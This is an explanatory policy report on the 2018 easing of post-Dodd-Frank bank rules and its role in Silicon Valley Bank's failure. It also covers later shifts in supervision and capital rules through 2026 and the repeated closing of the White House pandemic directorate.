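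Mid-sized banks lobbied for more. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the $50 billion threshold. His bank had about $40 billion in assets and was growing toward that level. He argued that banks like his did not endanger the financial system and that the stricter standards would divert resources from lending to young companies. Coffee's account predicts this kind of persistent, technical lobbying. Its effect is harder to judge, because officials like Tarullo, who had no bank to protect, also thought the threshold was too low. The lobbying may have influenced how far Congress went more than whether it acted.

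Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, sponsored the bill. Several Democrats helped him write it, and it had 25 cosponsors by March 2018. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2018) supported it as a way to promote growth and make regulation "efficient, effective, and appropriately tailored". The House Republican Study Committee's *S. 2155* (2018) similarly presented the bill as a cure for government overreach in finance.

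The bill also simplified capital rules for community banks and relaxed some mortgage rules. It let consumers freeze their credit reports and kept certain medical debts off veterans' credit records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*. A senator could therefore defend voting for it to constituents without mentioning the $250 billion threshold.

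Republicans had only 51 seats in the Senate, so they needed Democratic votes to reach 60. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31 on March 14, 2018, with support from 16 Democrats and one independent who caucused with them. Several of these Democrats were running for re-election that year in states Donald Trump had won. The House passed the Senate's text 258 to 159 on May 22, under a rule that allowed no amendments, with 33 Democrats in favor. Trump signed it two days later.

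Most Democrats opposed the bill. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said of the large banks that "the last thing we should be doing is deregulating them" (Common Dreams, 2018). Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said taxpayers would pay for the "bank giveaway bill". Both were responding to an estimate published on March 5 by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which calculates the cost of bills for Congress.

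### The estimate of the risk

In *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018), the Congressional Budget Office described the yearly chance that a systemically important institution would fail or a financial crisis would occur as small under existing law and "slightly greater" under the bill. It gave no percentage for either. It also said the higher threshold would make a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets more likely to fail.

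CBO also estimated that the bill would add $671 million to federal deficits over ten years. Expected bank failures accounted for about $183 million of that, or 27 percent. This included $28 million in expected costs to the FDIC from easing the standards for large regional banks, and most of the rest came from the provisions on community banks. The Senate Banking Committee's *Brown Statement On CBO Score Of S.2155, The Dodd-Frank Roll Back Bill* wrongly presented the whole $671 million as a result of the greater risk that a giant bank would fail. The Washington Examiner's *Senate bank regulatory relief bill would raise risk of a bailout* wrongly attributed most of it to bank failures.

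The largest item, a net $432 million, came mostly from supervision fees that banks with less than $250 billion in assets would no longer pay the Federal Reserve. CBO based that figure on the version of the bill that the committee approved in December 2017. The version that passed the Senate kept the fees for banks above $100 billion and required the Federal Reserve to adjust them to the lighter rules, so much of the lost income that CBO counted probably did not apply to the final law.

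CBO's $28 million figure is an average over many possible futures, in most of which no large regional bank fails, so it isn't an estimate of the likely damage from a failure. For example, if a failure would cost the FDIC $14 billion, raising its chance over the decade by 0.2 percentage points would add $28 million to the average. The estimate also subtracted the fees that the FDIC would collect from other banks within the ten years to recover its losses. Because it covered only the federal budget, it left out losses to shareholders, borrowers and the wider economy, which were the main reason for the stricter standards.

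## How much the easing contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

When California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, the bank had about $212 billion in assets and was in Category IV, the group with the lightest requirements under the tailoring rules. Its collapse was then the second-largest bank failure in American history. The rules in force before 2018 would probably have exposed its shortage of easily sold assets a year earlier. But they would have captured only a small part of its losses, and supervisors who already knew about many of its problems had not made it fix them.

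### How the bank failed

The bank served technology and life science companies, many of them start-ups funded by venture capital. As investment in these companies surged, they deposited the money at the bank, and its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The bank was already above the old $50 billion threshold when Congress changed the law, and its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021. Federal insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor, so a company with millions in its account had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

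The bank's managers put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid the low interest rates of those years. Fixed-rate securities made up 56 percent of the bank's assets, compared with less than 30 percent at the largest American banks, according to MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). A bond that pays $1.50 a year for six years and then returns $100 is worth about $85 once new bonds pay 4.5 percent.

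A bank can keep bonds on its books at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* explains that a bank that sells some of these bonds generally has to revalue all of them at market prices. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds were worth over $15 billion less than their recorded value. That loss was larger than the bank's tangible common equity, a strict measure of the owners' money, which was $11.8 billion. The loss would have disappeared as the bonds were repaid, but they had an average of 6.2 years left to run, and depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

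Silicon Valley Bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges against rising rates. Their pay depended on short-term profits and did not depend on risk.

Deposits began to shrink in 2022 as the technology industry slowed. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, customers withdrew about $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

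The Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks later. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, oversaw the work and called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" in his letter introducing the Federal Reserve (2023) report. The reviewers had four main findings:

- The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.
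- When supervisors did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
- The tailoring rules and a less assertive approach to supervision reduced standards and made supervision less effective.

The dispute over the easing is mostly about the last finding. The reviewers supported that finding partly by working out which old requirements would have applied to the bank and whether the bank would have met them.

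### The liquidity rule

The liquidity coverage ratio is the old requirement most likely to have made a difference. Under the old rules, the full version would have applied to the bank because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion from the second quarter of 2020. Under the tailoring rules, no version applied before the bank failed. Federal Reserve staff later used the bank's reports to estimate what its ratio would have been.

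In December 2022, the ratio would have been 90.8 percent, leaving the bank about $8 billion short of the easily sold assets it would have needed. That shortfall was 9.2 percent of the cash the bank would be expected to lose in 30 days of stress, which implies an expected loss of about $87 billion and about $79 billion in assets that counted toward the ratio. The same calculation gives the February figures.

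| | December 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio under the full rule | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| Estimated shortfall | $8 billion | $14 billion |
| Implied cash loss over 30 days | $87 billion | $80 billion |
| Implied easily sold assets | $79 billion | $66 billion |

Meeting the minimum would not have given the bank enough cash to survive the run. With the extra $14 billion this required, it would have had about $80 billion of easily sold assets in February, but customers withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The extra assets would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the bank's actual holdings and those withdrawals. The rule implied that the bank might lose cash equal to about half its deposits in a month, which was far too optimistic.

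However, this comparison assumes that the run would have happened anyway and been just as large. Depositors left because they doubted the bank, and they might have doubted it less if it had been forced to strengthen its position in 2022. By the staff's estimates, the ratio was already slightly below 100 percent at the end of March 2022 and fell to 73.2 percent in September. The full rule would have required the bank to calculate the ratio every day, according to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, and to publish it every quarter. That could have put pressure on managers to act while the bank's losses were still small, though a published shortfall could also have started a run sooner.

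The bank's record with the liquidity rule that did apply is a reason to doubt that the liquidity coverage ratio would have prevented the failure. From July 2022, the bank had to pass its own 30-day liquidity stress test, and it repeatedly failed. Managers added some borrowing capacity, but too slowly, and switched to milder assumptions. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although it violated a federal regulation and they should have demanded immediate action. The liquidity coverage ratio would have been harder to evade because regulators set its assumptions, but supervisors would still have had to enforce it.

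The estimated shortfall also depends on the bank's foreign exposure. If that exposure had been below $10 billion, only the milder version of the rule would have applied, and the staff estimated that the bank would have passed a 70 percent version in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. They also noted that the bank might have kept its exposure below the limit to avoid the full rule.

Even the full ratio would not have stopped the bank from betting on low interest rates. The ratio counts a ten-year Treasury bond at its current market price, so a bank can pass while it has large losses on bonds it bought at higher prices. A related requirement, the net stable funding ratio, compares a bank's longer-term funding with its needs over a year. Regulators had proposed but not finalized this requirement when they wrote the tailoring rules, and the staff estimated that Silicon Valley Bank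 would have met it.

### The losses that counted as capital

Starting in 2021, the old rules would also have made the bank subtract from its capital any paper losses on bonds available for sale. At the end of 2022, these bonds were worth $26.1 billion and had cost $28.6 billion. After tax and other adjustments, the deduction would have been $1.9 billion. The bank's main capital ratio, which divides common shareholders' capital by assets weighted for risk, would have dropped from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent it needed, including a buffer.

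Most of Silicon Valley Bank's paper losses were on held-to-maturity bonds, and both the old and new rules let the bank leave those losses out when calculating its capital. The old rule would have covered only about $2.5 billion of the roughly $17.5 billion in losses. If the bank had subtracted the losses on all its bonds from its $13.7 billion in capital, the result would have been about negative $3 billion, or about zero after tax relief on the held-to-maturity losses. A rule covering all the bonds would therefore have shown that the bank was close to insolvent, but no such rule had ever existed for Congress and regulators to remove.

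The old rule might even have encouraged the bank to classify more of its bonds as held to maturity, where losses did not count.

The deduction could still have helped because it would have come earlier than the $1.8 billion loss that the bank announced on March 8, which was almost the same size. Under the old rule, the bank's capital ratio would have started to fall in early 2022, and managers might have raised money from investors many months before the run. The reviewers mention this possibility but do not estimate how likely it was. Of the other old capital requirements, the bank would have met the supplementary leverage ratio, which compares capital with a broad measure of the bank's size. It would also eventually have had to calculate its risk-weighted assets by a more complex method, but nobody knows what the result would have been.

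### Stress tests and plans

Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve would have stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank every year from 2020. The easing pushed the first test back to 2024, a year after the bank failed.

The stress tests that Silicon Valley Bank missed would probably have revealed little about its exposure to rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios from 2020 to 2022 described deep recessions in which short-term rates fell to nearly zero or stayed there, and long-term rates were also very low. Since bonds gain value when rates fall, the bank's large bond holdings would have looked like a strength. The 2022 test would also have started from the bank's position at the end of 2021, before its losses had built up.

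The bank's own stress tests had a better chance of finding the problem. The old rules would have required two a year, including scenarios designed around the bank's particular weaknesses. A realistic scenario would have combined rising interest rates with start-ups spending down their deposits. But the bank would have designed the scenarios itself, and in November 2022 supervisors told it that its interest rate simulations were "not reliable". Its managers had already changed their assumptions to get rid of a bad result, and they could have done so again.

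Without the easing, the bank would also have had to submit its first capital plan in April 2019, three years earlier than it did. From July 2019 it would have had to submit a resolution plan for its holding company too, but that would have added little because more than 98 percent of the company's assets were in the bank, which submitted its own plan under the separate FDIC rule in December 2022.

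### The delay in closer supervision

In July 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank teams from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, to match the new law. The Fed estimated that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The delay may have contributed as much to the bank's failure as any of the missing rules.

Before a new team took over in 2021, examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity "strong". The bank's funding looked safe because they used a common measure of deposit stability that did not distinguish small insured accounts from large uninsured ones. They also carried out only limited liquidity reviews, as guidelines for smaller banks allowed. The new team inherited the favorable ratings and was reluctant to reverse them quickly. In November 2021, it found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity,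 but some staff questioned whether they could reasonably lower a rating that was only a few months old.

The new team did find many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems that a bank has to fix), about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve lists six on liquidity, all from November 2021, and only one on interest rate risk, from November 2022. At least a dozen concerned computer systems and data security.

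In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they only gave advice until November 2022. They did not lower any of the bank's ratings until August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement for the bank to improve its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The old rules would not have required them to work faster.

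Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that supervisors had also looked at the wrong things. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Kupiec (2023) said that almost all of their findings concerned models and procedures, and that none addressed the danger in the bank's mix of deposits or its true capital level. He pointed out that the bank disclosed the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds every quarter.

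Kupiec somewhat overstates his case, because the liquidity findings included the bank's analysis of its deposits and its plan for raising cash in an emergency. But he is right about the bonds, because any examiner could have compared the published losses with the bank's capital, regardless of what Congress did in 2018.

### The disagreement over the 2018 law

The Federal Reserve's reviewers wrote that the higher requirements under the old rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). They also warned that the causes of a single failure are difficult to separate.

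The Federal Reserve's inspector general put more weight on supervisors, who in its view had not adapted as the bank grew. It also blamed managers for concentrating the bank's risks and ignoring early signs of trouble as rates rose (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). These findings don't rule out the easing as a contributing factor. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, counted this report and the Federal Reserve's own review as the two official inquiries that named it as one. GAO, in a third inquiry, called for supervisors to act sooner when banks don't fix problems.

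*A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases rather than the 2018 law. Higher rates did cause the losses on the bonds. But most other banks survived the same rates, so rates alone cannot explain why Silicon Valley Bank failed. Safeguards against bank failures are also supposed to work when economic conditions worsen for banks.

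### The new review in 2026

The Federal Reserve has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct another review. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, announced the hiring in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). She had wanted an independent review since June 2023, according to her speech announcing the *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as a quick internal effort with a limited scope.

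Bowman presented Starling's first findings in London on September 18, 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their slow response to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion over who could make decisions. It also found no evidence that social media sped up the run, though the 2023 reviewers had thought it did.

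Once quotes Bowman's statement that "the delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate," and takes it to mean that the 2018 law was not a cause of the failure in supervision. But the statement concerns only how fast supervisors acted on the bank's weaknesses. It does not show that the easing did no harm, because it leaves open whether the old rules would have led the bank to hold more assets that were easy to sell. Asking what supervisors knew in March 2022 also gives little weight to the earlier years, when the higher threshold let the bank avoid closer supervision.

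The Federal Reserve did not publish Starling's full report in September, so outsiders could not check the basis for this conclusion. The preliminary version assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Starling also had trouble getting documents and interviews with former officials, according to press reports that Warren cites.

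Warren questioned Starling's independence because of its ties to Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 easing as vice chair for supervision. She also noted that Bowman had voted for the easing. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that some policy analysts were also worried, and that Starling's founder said the firm was concerned with "facts, not politics". The 2023 review had a similar weakness, since Barr had helped to develop the Dodd-Frank Act at the Treasury, so neither he nor Bowman was a neutral judge of the easing.

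Starling's second interim review gave supervisors more credit. It found that they had taken substantial action but had not resolved the bank's weaknesses because the Federal Reserve Board and the regional Reserve Banks shared responsibility. Bowman summarized the review in testimony published on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

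The evidence suggests that the easing weakened the bank and delayed closer scrutiny of it, but nobody has shown that the old rules would have prevented the failure. The case against the easing rests mainly on the Federal Reserve's decisions to drop the full liquidity ratio and to raise the threshold for large-bank supervision, which delayed that supervision by three years. The 2018 law did not require either decision.

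## Weakening safeguards without changing the law

Congress voted on the 2018 law in public, and regulators published the tailoring rules for comment. Officials can also weaken a safeguard by demanding more proof from examiners, leaving a power unused, or employing fewer people. None of these steps requires a vote in Congress, and some never appear in a public document.

### Examiners who needed more proof

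After Silicon Valley Bank failed, staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that their work had changed while Randal Quarles was vice chair for supervision, from 2017 to 2021. They described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion, and show due process before acting against a bank. No formal policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and colleagues' behavior. They gathered more evidence than before, which caused delays, and in some cases they took no action.

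Two decisions about Silicon Valley Bank fit this description. In 2021, supervisory staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems with its information technology. They dropped the matter because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it. Later that year, the new supervisory team considered giving the bank's governance a less-than-satisfactory rating of "Deficient-1", but officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that the team did not yet have enough evidence. Many interviewees linked the delay to a sense that supervisors now had to prove a bank was unsafe, whereas previously the bank had to show that it was sound.

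Supervisors were also reluctant to prepare the bank for the stricter standards before it reached $100 billion in assets. Senior officials had worried that examiners would "pull forward" those standards and apply them to smaller banks.

In 2018, the Federal Reserve confirmed that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and in April 2021 it made this principle a rule. The principle was not new, so restating it did not remove any power, but it may have made examiners less willing to criticize a bank that had ignored guidance without breaking a rule.

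The hours scheduled for supervising the bank also fell, by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly. The pandemic explains part of the fall in 2020, but hours had been declining since 2017. Across the Federal Reserve system, the number of supervision staff grew steadily from 2009 to 2016, then fell 3 percent by 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent.

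Those two figures imply that assets per supervisor rose about 41 percent. Consumer prices rose about 22 percent over the same years, so the increase after inflation was closer to 16 percent. A bank that doubles in size also doesn't necessarily need twice as many examiners. The drop in hours at Silicon Valley Bank is therefore better evidence of weaker supervision than the national figures.

Quarles disputed the account, telling Bloomberg News that there had never been a "policy initiative" on supervisory hours and that it was "not true" that guidance had been weakened, according to Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB*. This doesn't contradict the staff, who also said there was no formal policy, but it shows how hard such a change is to prove. Most of the evidence comes from interviews after the failure with people who had reason to explain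 their own inaction, in a review overseen by Quarles's successor. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog was skeptical of the explanation. The reviewers thought the shift had played a role but found it difficult to judge how much it had affected the bank.

### Powers the Oversight Council stopped using

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision only if two thirds of its voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore block any designation. The council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

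The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four firms as systemically important: the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial in September 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018, none of them was still designated.

GE Capital was the first company to lose its designation, in June 2016, while Obama was still president. Its parent, General Electric, had decided to sell most of the business. GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so its failure would have done far less damage than in 2013. The prospect of losing the designation may have encouraged the sales, in which case the safeguard worked.

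MetLife sued. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington threw out its designation for three main reasons:

- The council's own guidance had committed it to assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress. For MetLife, it had assumed the distress and considered only the consequences.
- It had not adequately estimated the losses that MetLife's distress would cause other firms.
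- It had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The first point was the most contestable. Dodd-Frank lets the council designate a firm if the firm's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability, which can be read as an instruction to assume the distress. A regulator that must show a large firm is likely to get into trouble may have to wait until the trouble has started. But almost any large firm looks dangerous if the regulator assumes it will fail.

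An appeals court heard the government's appeal in October 2016 but never decided it. After the change of administration, the council agreed with MetLife to end the case, and the court dismissed the appeal in January 2018, leaving in place the ruling by one trial judge that had ended the designation.

The council released AIG in September 2017, with three members opposed. AIG was much smaller than in 2008 and had wound down most of the derivatives business that had nearly destroyed it. Prudential's release in October 2018 is harder to explain by a fall in risk, because the company's assets had grown since 2013. The council relied partly on further analysis of what would happen if Prudential's customers withdrew their money, and on oversight by state insurance regulators. Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued that the release was unwise and illegal.

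In December 2019, the council made new designations harder. Its new guidance favored addressing risky activities across the industry and committed the council to weighing costs, benefits and the likelihood of distress before designating a firm. The council dropped those commitments in November 2023, under President Biden, which made designation easier again, but it had made no new designations by the time he left office in January 2025.

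The council's research arm also shrank. Dodd-Frank created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to collect data and study risks across the financial system. Large financial firms fund it, so Congress doesn't have to approve its budget each year, but its director sets that budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary. Under the first Trump administration, the office planned to cut its budget by about a quarter, to roughly $76 million, and its staff from more than 200 to about 140. Around 40 employees received layoff notices in August 2018. The first director had left at the end of 2017, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until 2019.

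The office later regained some of its money and staff. In 2025, Republican senators tried to cut its funding through a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision did not qualify. The funding arrangement protected the office somewhat from Congress but very little from the Treasury. The administration had made the first cuts just after the MetLife ruling required more analysis from the council, shrinking the office that could have supplied it.

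### The capital proposal of 2023

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed the last major part of the Basel III agreement, often called the "Basel III endgame". It would have changed how banks measure risk when they calculate the capital they need. For example, a bank that must hold 7 percent against a $400,000 mortgage needs $14,000 of capital if the mortgage counts at half its value, and $11,200 if it counts at 40 percent. Regulators can therefore raise or lower the capital a bank must hold a good deal without changing the 7 percent.

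The proposal would have applied a stricter method to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, undoing much of the 2019 tailoring, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Regulators estimated that it would raise the affected companies' main capital requirement by 16 percent in total. The Federal Reserve's board was split on the proposal from the start, and banks campaigned hard against it. Ann Wagner, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, later said it would have had "drastic consequences for everyday Americans", according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Full Committee Highlights Policy Alignment with Prudential Regulators*.

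Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version of the 2023 proposal in September 2024, with a 9 percent increase for the eight Category I banks, those most important to the world's financial system. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said he supported it, according to Regulatory Report. But regulators had not formally issued the new version when the administration changed in January 2025. The 2026 proposals formally rescinded the 2023 one, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. The strongest regulatory response to the 2023 bank failures therefore never took effect.

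### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Regulators then moved in the other direction. The table separates the changes they had finished by December 1, 2026, from those they had only proposed or planned.

| Change | Status | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leverage requirement for Category I banks | Final; in force since April 1, 2026 | Rule |
| More disclosure about stress tests, and steadier capital requirements based on them | Final on September 30, 2026 | Rule |
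| New risk-based capital requirements for banks of all sizes | Proposed on March 19, 2026 | Rule |
| Regular increases in dollar thresholds | Proposal in preparation | Rule |
| New principles for examiners | Issued on October 29, 2025; replaced in April 2026 | Staff memo |
| Smaller supervision division | Plan reported in 2025 | Staffing decision |

The March 2026 proposals would lower the main capital requirement by 4.8 percent in total for banks in Categories I and II, by 5.2 percent for Categories III and IV, and by 7.8 percent for smaller banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). A Category IV bank that now needs $20 billion in capital would need about $1 billion less if its requirement fell by its group's average. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to release the proposals for comment, with Barr against,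 and the FDIC's board was unanimous.

Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision, accepted that the first reforms after 2008 had been necessary but argues that regulators set requirements on low-risk activities too high. The agencies want banks to lend more and to win back business, such as mortgages, from less regulated firms. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame", as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Warsh* (2026) reported. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, called the administration's program "the most deregulatory campaign we've ever seen", according to *US regulators defend bank reforms, stablecoins*.

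One part of the package would tighten the rules by making banks in Categories III and IV count paper losses on bonds available for sale, with the change phased in over five years. The tailoring rules had removed that requirement for banks like Silicon Valley Bank, and the proposal would also extend it to mostly domestic banks that never faced it before 2019. Losses on bonds held to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's paper losses, would still not count.

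Bowman told the House committee on December 1 that she expected to finish the capital rules soon, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve was also preparing to raise the dollar thresholds in its own regulations in five-year steps. When thresholds are fixed, inflation brings more banks under the stricter rules each year, which is the reverse of the policy drift that Hacker described. House Republicans have asked for similar adjustments to the thresholds for the four categories of large banks.

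The leverage rule is already in force. A leverage ratio does not adjust for how risky a bank's assets are. The eight banking groups in Category I previously had to meet 5 percent at the holding company and 6 percent at their insured banks. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* gives the new formula as 3 percent plus half of each group's extra capital requirement for its importance to the financial system, with a cap of 4 percent for the insured banks. A group with an extra requirement of 1.5 percent would have to meet 3.75 percent. An insured bank that falls short of the new level no longer automatically loses its "well capitalized" status.

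Regulators argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding Treasury bonds because it required as much capital against them as against risky loans. The Federal Reserve estimated that the change would reduce requirements at the holding companies by less than 2 percent, according to Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*. The reduction is larger at the insured banks. The Federal Reserve responded that most of the capital freed there could not go to shareholders, because the holding company still needs it. But the group can move that capital to other parts of its business, where it no longer directly protects the insured bank.

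The stress test changes grew partly out of a legal dispute. In December 2024, the Federal Reserve said it would revise the tests, citing recent changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the test scenarios, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. In 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed inviting comments on its models and scenarios and averaging each bank's results over two years, according to its *Introduction* (2026) to that year's test. If a bank's result called for 3 percent of extra capital one year and 5 percent the next, averaging would require it to hold 4 percent, so only half of the increase would apply at first.

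The Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February to keep the existing capital requirements from the tests until 2027. In September, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to make the tests more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile.

More openness about the tests lets banks challenge a bad model and plan their capital, but Barr and other critics have warned that banks could also arrange their holdings to do well on a test they know in advance. A long comment process could also slow the addition of new risks, which matters because the tests before 2023 missed the risk of rising interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* also found that the proposed model changes would reduce the losses that banks show in the tests, and therefore the capital they need.

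### New instructions for examiners

The pressure that staff described after 2018 was unwritten, but in October 2025 the Federal Reserve put similar expectations in writing. It told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks", meaning those that could seriously harm a bank's finances, and to be more selective about issuing formal findings. The staff memo acknowledged "a significant shift from past operating practices", according to Regulatory Report's *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach to Bank Supervision* adds that the Fed would conduct fewer reviews comparing similar large banks with one another.

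Bowman said in the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement that the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision rather than narrow it. She has argued that other issues distracted examiners from the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) made a similar argument, comparing modern bank examination to "management consulting". Silicon Valley Bank's record gives this argument some support, since 20 of the bank's 31 open findings came under governance and controls.

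The same record also contains evidence against part of the new approach. Under the new principles, examiners should not give a bank's management rating disproportionate weight in its overall rating (Simpson Thacher, *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities*, 2025). When examiners finally lowered Silicon Valley Bank's overall rating to less than satisfactory in August 2022, they failed it only on management and still rated its capital, assets, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk satisfactory. Without the extra weight on management, they might not have lowered the overall rating. Bowman could reply that examiners who had concentrated on financial risk would already have failed the bank on liquidity.

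The Federal Reserve also plans to bring back "supervisory observations", a milder form of criticism that it ended in 2013. For three years, examiners at Silicon Valley Bank raised interest rate risk only as advice, and the bank did not fix it. Barr, who remained on the board, argued in a speech on the day the principles came out that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before risks build up.

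In April 2026, Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) replaced the first memo, which was less than six months old. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that the update favors banks on balance and pointed out that such changes can take effect without the process required for a regulation. Senators have also questioned Bowman about reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. The reports are unproven, but examiners who believe them may become more cautious regardless of the memo's instructions.

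Bowman also planned to cut the staff of the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation division by roughly 30 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). The division, based in Washington, sets supervisory policy, oversees the regional Reserve Banks' examination teams and approves enforcement actions against large banks. The Reserve Banks employ the teams that examine most banks from day to day, so the cut would not mean 30 percent fewer examiners. A later vice chair could withdraw the new principles with another memo, but would need much longer to replace experienced staff who had left.

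## The White House pandemic directorate and its repeated abolition

The White House can reorganize its own staff even more freely than the Federal Reserve can rewrite its instructions to examiners. Since 1998, presidents have set up a health security unit on the national security staff four times, and each time they or their successors later undid it. The third of these reversals, the closure of the pandemic directorate in May 2018, became famous because COVID-19 followed. A Democratic president had made the second.

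### The cycle since 1998

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Clinton White House adds a health security adviser to the National Security Council staff | |
| 2001 | Bush White House drops the post | About 2½ years |
| By November 2002 | Bush White House creates a biodefense office at the Homeland Security Council | Under 2 years |
| May 2009 | Obama White House merges the two councils' staffs, and the biodefense office disappears | About 6½ years |
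| Fall 2016 | Obama White House creates the pandemic directorate | Over 7 years |
| May 2018 | Trump White House disbands it | About 1½ years |
| January 2021 | Biden White House restores it | Over 2½ years |
| January 2025 | Trump White House revokes the order that required it | 4 years |

Kenneth Bernard, a Public Health Service doctor, held the first post. He worked on President Clinton's staff from August 1998 to January 2001, according to his official biography, the Defense Science Board's *Kenneth Bernard* (2023). The incoming Bush administration dropped the post, and Bernard went to work on health issues for Senator Bill Frist, according to Stanford Medicine. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of fall 2001, the White House "suddenly" re-created an office with five people and put him in charge, Bernard recalled in PBS NewsHour's *Why U.S. national security community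 has never prioritized public health until now*. His appointment dates from November 2002, nearly two years after he had left, though some accounts say this took a year. The office belonged to the Homeland Security Council, a separate body that President Bush had set up after September 11.

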